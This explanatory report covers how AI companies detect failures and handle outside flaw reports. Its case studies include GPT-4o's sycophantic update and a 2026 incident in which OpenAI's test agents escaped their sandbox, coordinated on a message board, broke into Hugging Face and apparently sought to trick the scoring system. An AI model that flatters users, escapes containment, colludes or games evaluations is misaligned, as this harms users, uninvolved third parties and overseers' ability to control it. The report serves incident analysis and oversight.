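OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This matters because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice, a use that OpenAI admits had not been a primary focus.

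OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good before the release. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model before the release said its behaviour felt slightly off.

None of the release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave two sets of favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease. On his blog, Willison (2025) described that decision as the biggest mistake.

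The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this failure. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A more sycophantic model can do better on all of these, because people may well enjoy flattering answers and rate them highly. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, so OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by measuring that approval. Testing more users would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

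In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually but together weakened the main training signal holding sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

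After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and its own internal signals for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user on OpenAI's community forum complained that the model gave absurd, unearned praise and called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. A complaint like this contains much more information than a thumbs-down, including the behaviour, an example and the reason it is harmful, so the company can build a test from it. But this user was responding to OpenAI's explanation, so the post doesn't show how the company first learned of the problem.

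OpenAI does not separate what users told it from what its own staff noticed over that weekend, and some of its testers had sensed a problem before the release. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for the value of outside reports than the two Claude cases. It does show that users' ratings can mislead a company even when the same users' written complaints are useful.

OpenAI recognised the failure three days after the release began, compared with weeks for the Claude problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update reached them within about a day, and the change was visible in ordinary conversation. When a failure affects almost everyone at once, users' reports are likely to agree, unlike the contradictory complaints about Claude.

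OpenAI said it would now treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not actively publicised this one because it expected the effects to be minor, and the lack of notice must have made it harder for users to link what they were seeing to a recent change.

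### The intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym escaped their isolated test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's servers. The people harmed were not using OpenAI's product and had no way of knowing that OpenAI was involved.

The timeline below draws on OpenAI's technical report on the incident and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

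| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance does not reach the leaders who later handle the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious network activity | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
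| July 5 | Monitors raise an alert after an internal service fails | Staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and rebuild it; evaluations resume on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI does not know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents | It does not know who is operating them |
| July 17 | OpenAI learns of the disclosure | It contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its own data |
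| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigates |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own automated system, which uses language models to pick out real threats in security data. The system detected the attack by connecting several signals. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Investigators may therefore need to have a suitable model ready before an incident.

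Hugging Face's disclosure of July 16 named no culprit because the company did not know who was responsible. It therefore could not send a report to the responsible developer, and publishing what it knew was one of the few ways to reach that developer. OpenAI read the disclosure and got in touch the next day, but only to find out whether it was a victim.

The alert that led OpenAI to Hugging Face came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the intrusion. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same account on the outside service. Neither company had enough evidence to establish the connection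 until they combined their findings.

OpenAI's first public statement, published on July 21, can mislead readers about who noticed what. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems when the two teams connected. The fuller account in August shows that OpenAI detected activity in its own systems six days after the main intrusion had ended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed the company's ignorance of the breach among the main findings.

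The earlier warnings are more troubling than the delay in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, the monitoring tool worked and staff correctly identified the cause of the alert, but they let the evaluation continue. On July 5, responders treated the failed service as a security problem, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not yet understand what the message board and internet access implied about its ability to contain the agents.

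Two outside organisations also investigated. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the answers to the evaluation, but the investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers.

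The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited what they could add. Almost all their data came from July 7 to 13, so it did not cover the warnings of May and June. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and did not see its report before publication. Their review is therefore useful evidence about what the agents did, but the public account of who at OpenAI noticed the early signs and how they responded depends on OpenAI.

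OpenAI is now extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the evaluation continued unless someone decided to stop it. The company is also defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop an evaluation.

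OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would catch a different kind of failure, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail and had used hindsight to improve the monitors in its review. A faster alert would also have achieved little in June, when staff received a warning two weeks ahead and judged it unimportant.

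Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, which suggests that it responded more slowly than it wanted.

### Four types of blind spot

The four cases show different ways a company with extensive checks can still miss a failure. Most cases involve more than one of these ways.

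| Case | Main blind spot | What internal checks showed | Time until the company understood | Other blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | An average that hides a subgroup | No clear decline | About four weeks from the first bug to the first fix | Quality tests did not run continuously on customers' servers |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Test conditions unlike real use | No fault that staff could reproduce at first | About six weeks from the first complaints to the last fix | The tests before release left out one that showed a decline |
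| ChatGPT, 2025 | An unmeasured property | Good scores, but uneasy testers | Three days from the start of the release | OpenAI gave too little weight to the testers' unease |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | A signal present but not acted on | Alerts on June 27 and July 5 | Nine days from the start of the intrusion; about eight weeks from the first observation by staff | Monitoring did not alert OpenAI to the intrusion itself |

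No single improvement would help in all of these cases. OpenAI could have run its existing evaluations on ten times as many questions and still not measured sycophancy. A sycophancy test would not have helped Anthropic find its routing error, but its existing quality measures might have revealed the error if engineers had compared results from different groups of servers. Comparing groups inside the company would not have helped much with the Claude Code bug, because internal conditions were suppressing it.

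The Hugging Face case is a less clear example of a blind spot, because on June 27 the monitor raised an alert and staff wrongly dismissed it. A company that measures only its monitors' recall would count that alert as a success. To find such failures, it also has to record the alerts that staff dismiss and check later whether the dismissals were right.

Outside reports contributed something different in each case. Complaints about Claude gave Anthropic a reason to distrust averages that looked normal, and reproducible examples from Claude Code users covered conditions that employees lacked. Hugging Face gave OpenAI the rest of the evidence it needed. OpenAI might not have needed outside reports about ChatGPT if it had listened to its own testers.

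### How often are complaints right?

These four cases can't give a rate, for the same reason that Bajaj's collection of public failures couldn't. Companies tend to write postmortems when users turn out to be right, and they have little reason to publish a detailed account when they investigate a wave of complaints and find nothing.

One company might get 5 waves of complaints in a year and another 40, with 4 waves at each caused by real failures. Both would publish 4 postmortems, so an outsider couldn't tell that complaints were right 80% of the time at the first company and 10% at the second.

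The published record leaves out false complaints, but it may also leave out true ones that a company failed to confirm and wrongly dismissed, since neither kind produces a postmortem. This could easily have happened with the session bug in Claude Code if nobody had found a way to reproduce it.

Users who correctly report a problem may still be wrong about its cause. In its 2025 account, Anthropic explicitly denied ever reducing Claude's quality because of demand, time of day or server load, which suggests that some users suspected it of doing so. If the denial is true, those users had noticed a real decline but misjudged its cause. A company that dismisses a report because its explanation is wrong may miss the failure that prompted it.

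To learn how often complaints are right, a company would have to record every wave of complaints as it arrives and what the investigation found, including when it found nothing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives such figures in its accounts of these cases.

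## Designing the channel and the report form

A company can choose how people report its failures and what information it asks them for. Those choices affect how many failures it hears about and how long each one takes to investigate.

### Why most failures go unreported

A failure produces a report only if someone recognises it, knows where to report it and thinks a report is worth the trouble. The pharmacy chain had 1,200 failures in a month, and customers reported 80 of them. Perhaps they recognised 400, knew about the reporting form in half of those cases, and filled it in 40% of the time when they did. If every customer knew about the form and used it for 60% of the failures they recognised, the chain would receive 240 reports, but still none about the 800 failures that nobody recognised.

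In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for failures and signs that users had noticed them. The model marked 63% of the conversations as containing a failure, and in 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In the most common pattern, the user left the conversation. Other users accepted a confident wrong answer or got a plausible answer to a question they hadn't asked.

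Some users who stayed silent may have noticed the failure and left because of it. Most of the conversations also had only one question and one answer, so they contain no later message in which the user could have objected. In longer conversations, the share of silent failures fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof then had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions and found far fewer failures, most of them still silent. The original users never saw the new answers, so this test can't show whether people now complain more often.

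Professionals have trouble recognising AI errors too. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is too small to give an error rate for health care, and ECRI published it while promoting its own reporting service.

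People who recognise a failure may not know they can report it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that inexperienced chatbot users often abandoned a task because they didn't know they could give feedback. One said ChatGPT "never asked me to." Feedback in that study includes correcting the chatbot during the conversation, so these users missed a step even simpler than filing a report.

Others expect no reply, sometimes from experience. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. His evidence included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response, as he recounts in Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

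ECRI replies to everyone who submits a report. Its Problem Reporting Network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972, free of charge, and in August 2026 ECRI added a route for suspected AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. Clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate every submission and tell the submitter what they found. A company with millions of users couldn't investigate every thumbs-down this way, but it could send an automatic receipt with a case number, then a short message when an analyst closes the case. ECRI gives no figures on whether its replies bring in more reports, but people who hear back at least know that someone read their report.

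Some failures are hard to recognise in a single conversation because each output looks acceptable by itself, but users can sometimes find them by comparing what they have each seen. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes how Twitter users' efforts to detect racial and gender bias in the site's image cropping inspired experts to test the algorithm more rigorously. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that expert audits often miss problems that arise, or that people recognise as harmful, only in a particular setting. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) identifies ordinary users' firsthand knowledge of such settings as a main source of their strength. Its evidence comes from case studies of users who found a problem, so it doesn't show how often users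 overlook one.

A public forum lets users compare their experiences, which a private feedback button doesn't, but it also shows attackers how to exploit any flaw that users describe there. A company could therefore use a forum for reports of odd or unfair behaviour and a private channel for reports of anything an attacker could use.

### Choosing a channel

| Channel | Who mostly uses it | Evidence that arrives | Main drawback |
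|---|---|---|---|
| Button in the product | Ordinary users | A rating and perhaps a comment; the software can attach the conversation, time and model version | Little explanation from the user |
| Web form | Users, affected third parties, researchers | Answers to set questions, plus files | People have to find it and finish it |
| Email | People who already know the address | Whatever the sender thinks to include | Staff have to ask for missing details |
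| Bug bounty (payment for reported flaws) | Security researchers | Steps that reproduce the flaw | Narrow scope and, often, secrecy terms |
| Independent intermediary | Researchers, professionals, people who don't know which company is responsible | Form answers, sometimes with the intermediary's own analysis | It can't repair the system itself |

A button reaches the most people because it is next to the answer, but they have to be able to find it. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied 32 products that ask for feedback on generative AI, from ChatGPT to eBay's own tools. They found that many of the buttons and forms were hard to find, used unclear terms and were designed with little thought to what users would get out of responding. The 24 people who scored the designs all worked at eBay, and 13 eBay users tried the improved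 prototype. The study is reasonable evidence about usability, but it doesn't show how many more real failures people would report with a better button.

Buttons also limit what people can explain. Google's thumbs-down menu lets a user mark an answer as unsafe or say that the system took a harmful action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it and found that they could not describe the method behind a jailbreak or track their report, and they received no acknowledgement. A menu like this would be enough for the methotrexate error if Google attached the conversation, because any pharmacist who read it would see that the dose was wrong.

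Bug bounties bring in better evidence because researchers want to be paid. But Longpre and colleagues note that many bounties exclude bias, misinformation and other problems with content, so a report of the wrong dose might not qualify. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts reports of only three under its vulnerability programme.

Payment also attracts weak reports, which people can now write with AI in minutes. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. Apple capped the number of reports a researcher could submit, with a 30-day wait. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, the cap stopped Bynario, an Italian startup, from reporting a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. The $200K is the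 top of the Bynario chief executive's estimate of the flaw's black-market price. Such a cap blocks good reports as well as bad ones, although Apple lets researchers request a higher quota and later contacted Bynario.

An intermediary is most useful when a flaw affects several companies or the reporter can't tell who is responsible. ECRI, for example, sends hazard reports to manufacturers, health-care providers and regulators. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a central body that would pass AI flaw reports to everyone they concern. For consumers, Frazier's *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (2026) suggests a complaint site run jointly by US state attorneys general. Frazier admits that its users may not represent the public, and would also invite reports of good and neutral experiences to reduce the bias.

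Intermediaries may matter more as companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers have trouble observing incidents with these models, and argue for reporting that spans the whole supply chain. If the pharmacy chain used such a model, the model's developer might have no log of the methotrexate conversation and would depend on the pharmacy chain to pass on the report.

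The chain probably needs a button in the app that opens a short form, with the same form on its website for doctors, relatives and others who aren't using the app. It should also offer security researchers a private address. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities and puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

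### What reporting forms ask for

To design FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Some countries use one of the twelve, an OECD framework, internally, but the public can't yet submit reports through it. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including security researchers who used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found.

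The forms range from 7 fields to 53. This table compares some of them with FLARE-AI's own form.

| Form | Total fields | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 7 | 4 | No |
| Anthropic, security flaws | 9–20 | 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 12–15 | 6–9 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 19 | 7 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 28–45 | 18–20 | No |
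| MITRE ATLAS, attacks on AI systems | 53 | 15 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 17–30 | 6 | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues identified five recurring design problems:

- Reporters have trouble finding the channels and learning how they work. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymity, while 9 provide for public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations.
- It is often unclear which flaws a system accepts, and the systems classify flaws and harms in incompatible ways.
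- The forms collect different information and often leave out details that triage staff need. Only CERT and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or plans to.
- Recipients seldom share what they receive, and no common machine-readable format exists for sharing it.
- Few systems tell people what to do with evidence that is illegal to possess.

Among the experts, researchers wanted a short form, while the staff who receive reports wanted more detail. But the number of fields is a poor guide to how much information a form collects. OpenAI's 7-field security form covers 11 of the kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues looked for, while its longer content form covers only 8. A company can therefore improve a form by changing its questions, without making it longer.

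The consultation may have missed some of what discourages ordinary users from reporting. The experts came from AI companies, universities, security bodies and similar organisations, mostly in North America and Europe, and none took part as an ordinary user.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. A yes to the third question ends the normal process. For all other reports, the form uses the first two answers to assign one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard), so reporters don't need to know these terms.

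The software then shows only the questions that fit. For instance, someone whose chatbot gave a wrong dose won't see questions about an attacker's resources. Every report has six required items:

- an identifier for the reporter, who can leave out contact details
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the time

Optional fields include the steps that reproduce the flaw, files, and a session identifier, which a company uses to find one conversation in its logs.

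Longpre and colleagues based several features of the form on the consultation. They added an "unknown" option so that reporters who can't tell which model they used don't have to guess. They also created separate severity ratings for harm to individuals and to society. Sycophancy, for example, may do little harm to one person but a great deal across millions.

The finished report is a JSON-LD file, a text format that labels each piece of information so that other software can interpret it. A database can then pick out the affected model without an editor having to find it in the text. FLARE-AI also uses the labels to suggest recipients, such as the model's developer, a security coordinator and an incident database. The reporter chooses which of them receive the report, or downloads it without sending it to anyone. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its server.

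This could save a lot of time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. However, each organisation may then have to triage the same report, and security researchers warned during the consultation that near-duplicates could flood the system. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, an Argentine news article on the launch, mentions experts' concerns about filtering out irrelevant reports and finding bodies with enough authority to validate cases.

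The survey behind FLARE-AI is good evidence of what is wrong with existing forms, but Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI itself increases reporting or speeds up triage, and they leave both to future work. When they released it on July 1, 2026, it was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one route, through the CERT Coordination Center's existing platform for software vulnerabilities, where experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Neither the launch post nor the university gives a count of reports received. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to take part.

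### One completed form

Suppose the pharmacy chain turns its assistant into an agent that can look up, change and cancel orders. A customer asks it to send her next delivery of blood pressure tablets to her sister's house. The agent cancels her repeat order instead and tells her it has updated the delivery. Eleven days later, no parcel arrives. A pharmacist gives her an emergency supply that afternoon, so she misses no doses.

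She opens the chain's form, which follows FLARE-AI's design. She answers no to all three opening questions because the pharmacist prevented any harm, so the form classifies her report as a hazard.

| Field | Who supplies it | Entry | How it helps the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | App | Ordering agent 4.2, with the exact version of the underlying model | Tests the version that failed, even if the chain has since replaced it |
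| Access route | App | Android app, signed in | Rules out the website, where the agent has different instructions |
| Time | App | September 14, 2026, 20:42, UK time | Checks what engineers had changed just before |
| Conversation | App, with her permission | Session identifier | Opens the right log without a search |
| Tools used | App | Order lookup, then order cancellation | Sees what the agent did as well as what it told her |
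| Request | Customer | "Send my next delivery to my sister's. Keep everything else the same." | Knows what should have happened |
| Result | Customer | No parcel on September 25 | Knows when and how the failure came to light |
| Effect | Customer | Emergency supply, no missed doses | Judges how urgent the case is |

The record of tool calls is the most useful entry here because it shows that the agent cancelled the order and never changed the address. The conversation shows only a customer asking for a change of address and the agent confirming it. An analyst who read only that might blame the courier for losing the parcel and close the report.

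The session identifier lets the analyst go straight to the right conversation. If the customer had sent an anonymous email saying that this happened "one evening in mid-September", the analyst couldn't look up her account and would have to search about ten days of conversations, which is 400,000 at 40,000 a day. The exact date would reduce that to 40,000, and the hour to perhaps 3,000. If the agent used its cancellation tool in 2% of those, the analyst would still have to read 60.

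Few customers could supply the first five entries. They don't know which model the chain uses, and they can't see the agent's tools. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version, the access route and the location to fix a flaw, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The best solution is for the app to fill in what the company knows and for customers to describe what only they know. This works only for reports made inside the product. A relative who uses the website would have to enter an approximate time and attach a screenshot, and the analyst would have to find the rest in the logs.

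### Permission to read the conversation

A session identifier gives access to the whole conversation, which in this case includes a customer's medication and her sister's address. The chain can also use it to identify her, so her report can't be anonymous if the form attaches the identifier automatically. Customers need to know this before they send a report, and they need a way to remove the identifier.

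The chain should ask for permission to read the conversation separately from permission to pass it to the model's developer or to train a model on it. Someone may be glad to help fix a fault but not want her medical questions in a training set. Companies do train on feedback; OpenAI, for example, has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If she refuses to share the conversation, she should still be able to send a description. The analyst can try to reproduce the failure from that, though with less chance of success.

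Consent is harder to get when the person harmed wasn't part of the conversation with the AI. A patient whose doctor relied on a wrong answer can report the harm, but she can't give the analyst permission to open the doctor's session. The analyst would have to ask the doctor as well.

Each recipient should also get no more information than it needs. FLARE-AI's design includes a scan for personal details in free-text answers, and it gives developers the full technical report and incident databases only the public part. In the pharmacy case, the developer needs the model version and the sequence of tools, but not the sister's address.

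### Protecting people who report in good faith

Outside researchers can get into legal trouble for the testing that finds a flaw. AI companies' terms usually forbid users from trying to produce harmful outputs, which is what a safety tester does. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules.

HackerOne, a platform that runs disclosure programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI testing in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), companies that adopt it agree to waive some of their terms of service, not to sue researchers, and to support them if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. It covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If the pharmacy chain adopted it, a researcher could safely test the chain's instructions and tools,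 but might still break the terms of the company that built the model. The chain would need to get that company's agreement or say clearly where its own protection ends.

Confidentiality terms can also discourage researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants then can't publish their findings without consent, even after a fix, and may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

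Some secrecy is reasonable, because criminals could use a working jailbreak before the developer blocks it, but it doesn't have to be permanent. Anthropic runs a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model that anyone can use without signing such an agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies straight away. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work for organisations that would benefit from looser rules, but Anthropic's programme supports their argument that a company can accept jailbreak reports on more open terms.

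Ordinary users may worry about losing their accounts for reporting a failure, especially if they were breaking a rule when it happened. Longpre and colleagues changed a label on their form from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the first version seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing. A plain statement of what the company will and won't do with a report would help more. Employees who report on their own company need stronger protection, since their employer can fire them.

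Anonymity protects all these groups, but it makes follow-up harder. The chain can reduce this problem by giving each anonymous reporter a private case number, which they can use to check for questions and answer them without giving a name.

### Material that is illegal to possess

For most failures, more evidence makes a better report, but child sexual abuse material is an exception. Possessing or sending it is a crime in many places, even as evidence and even if an AI system generated it. Someone who uploads such an image to a report form may commit an offence, and the company may then hold illegal material on its servers.

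The form therefore has to warn people before they upload anything. Of the twelve systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on this material, although Google directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content. FLARE-AI blocks the normal submission and tells the reporter which authorities to contact. Child-safety experts named the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. They also noted that people may file such a case under "harms to children" or "human rights", so FLARE-AI shows the warning for those categories too.

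Blocking the report protects the reporter and the company, but the engineers may then never learn that their model produces this material. Some of the experts suggested a second, stripped-down report alongside the one to the authority. It would include the model's name and the fact that someone had flagged this risk, but no images, no prompts and perhaps no free text. The developer could then start its own investigation, with legal advice, while the evidence went only to the authority.

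## Sorting reports and spotting a pattern

Once a report arrives, someone has to decide how urgent it is and who should deal with it. Triage has to handle both a report that is enough to act on by itself, such as one of a lethal dose, and a vague complaint that may mean nothing until fifty similar ones arrive.

Some of the most detailed public figures on triage come from curl, a free data transfer program with billions of installations. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explains why the project stopped paying for security reports in January 2026.

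### The steps of triage

Staff first acknowledge the report, giving the person a case number and any urgent advice. In its acknowledgement, the pharmacy chain could tell anyone who mentions a medicine to check the dose with a pharmacist before taking more. Staff can realistically reply fast when there are few reports. Over curl's first 477 reports, about six a month, the median first response took less than an hour, and Stenberg says the team never missed its 24-hour goal.

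Staff then check whether anyone is in immediate danger. They should do this before they look for duplicates, because a customer who reports a known dosing error may already have swallowed the tablets, even if engineers may learn nothing new from the report.

When a report repeats an earlier one, staff link it to the existing case and keep its date, version and reporter. Each case has three counts: reports, people affected and separate failures. If a patient, her daughter and her doctor all report the same wrong answer, the case has three reports, one person affected and one failure. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of a failure are one incident or many. A company that keeps all three counts can use either definition.

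Some duplicate reports are stronger evidence than others. Twelve reports from customers who each received a wrong dose show that the failure is common, but twelve reports from researchers who ran the same AI tool on the same code show only that the code has one flaw. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg attributes curl's duplicates to people running the same tools. According to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (2026), the bug bounty platform Immunefi now has a tool that can flag duplicates before a researcher submits them. This saves work on flaws in code, but if the pharmacy chain turned away customers' duplicate reports, it would lose the count that shows how far a failure has spread.

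Next, staff classify the failure, for example as wrong information, a wrong action, a privacy leak, unfair treatment, a security flaw or an outage. The categories need to allow for real faults of an unexpected kind. Of curl's 477 reports, 73 described vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, 311 described neither and one was undecided. If the team had checked only for vulnerabilities, it would have rejected the 92 bug reports along with the 311 that described neither.

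Finally, staff set the severity, name one person as the owner and give them a deadline. Choosing the right owner at the start avoids reassignments like those at Microsoft.

### A rule for severity

Reporters' own ratings are a poor guide to severity. curl used to pay about $500 for a low-severity vulnerability and almost $5,000 for a high one, so reporters had a reason to exaggerate. LWN, which covers free software, quotes Stenberg as saying "every report is labeled critical." His team rated only 3 of the 73 vulnerabilities high and none critical. Ordinary users can underrate severity if they don't realise how dangerous a wrong answer is.

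Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification for AI incidents, so each company needs to write its own rule. This one uses harm, reach, reversibility and whether the failure is continuing:

1. Start with the worst harm the failure could plausibly cause if nobody steps in. Annoyance or wasted time is low. Passing illness, or loss of money, data or service, is medium. Death, lasting injury or loss of legal rights is high.
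2. Raise the severity one level if at least two of these are true: the failure affects many people, its harm is irreversible, or it is still happening.
3. Treat "unknown" as true until someone has checked.

The deadline for a first decision on what to do is one hour for a critical case, the same day for high, three working days for medium and 30 days for low.

| Report | Worst plausible harm | Many people? | Irreversible? | Continuing? | Severity |
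|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant says to take methotrexate daily | Death (high) | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Critical |
| The agent cancels an order for blood pressure tablets instead of changing the address | Missed doses (medium) | Unknown | No | Yes | High |
| The assistant gave the wrong opening hours for one branch on a bank holiday, now past | Wasted trip (low) | No | No | No | Low |

The severity of the cancelled order could change within hours. An analyst can search the logs for other customers who asked for a new address and lost an order. If she finds none, the case drops to medium, but if she finds one who uses insulin, the worst plausible harm becomes death and the case becomes critical. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it may be hard to tell at first how many people a failure has harmed or whether the harm can be remedied, so any severity set at triage is provisional.

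A points system would be easier to automate, but a trivial fault that affects everyone could score higher than a rare one that kills people. Under this rule, a low-harm failure can rise only to medium. That may be too low for a failure like sycophancy, so staff should also rate the harm to society, as reporters do on FLARE-AI's form.

For security flaws, staff also have to consider whether attackers already know about them. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that, to set priorities, they need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that secrecy now matters much less because attackers can find the same flaws with their own language models. If he is right, staff can't safely leave a serious flaw for later just because nobody has published it.

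### When complaints rise

A customer who writes that the assistant "seems worse lately" gives staff almost nothing to investigate. They may close the case, but they should still include it in the weekly count because it could help reveal a pattern.

If complaints arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. Suppose the pharmacy chain normally gets 50 complaints a week and this week gets 75:

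(75 − 50) / √50 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations

The exact Poisson probability of 75 or more complaints in a week is about 1 in 1,700, so chance alone would produce such a week about once in 33 years. This assumes customers used the assistant about as much as usual. If the number of conversations also rose by half, the chain should expect 75 complaints.

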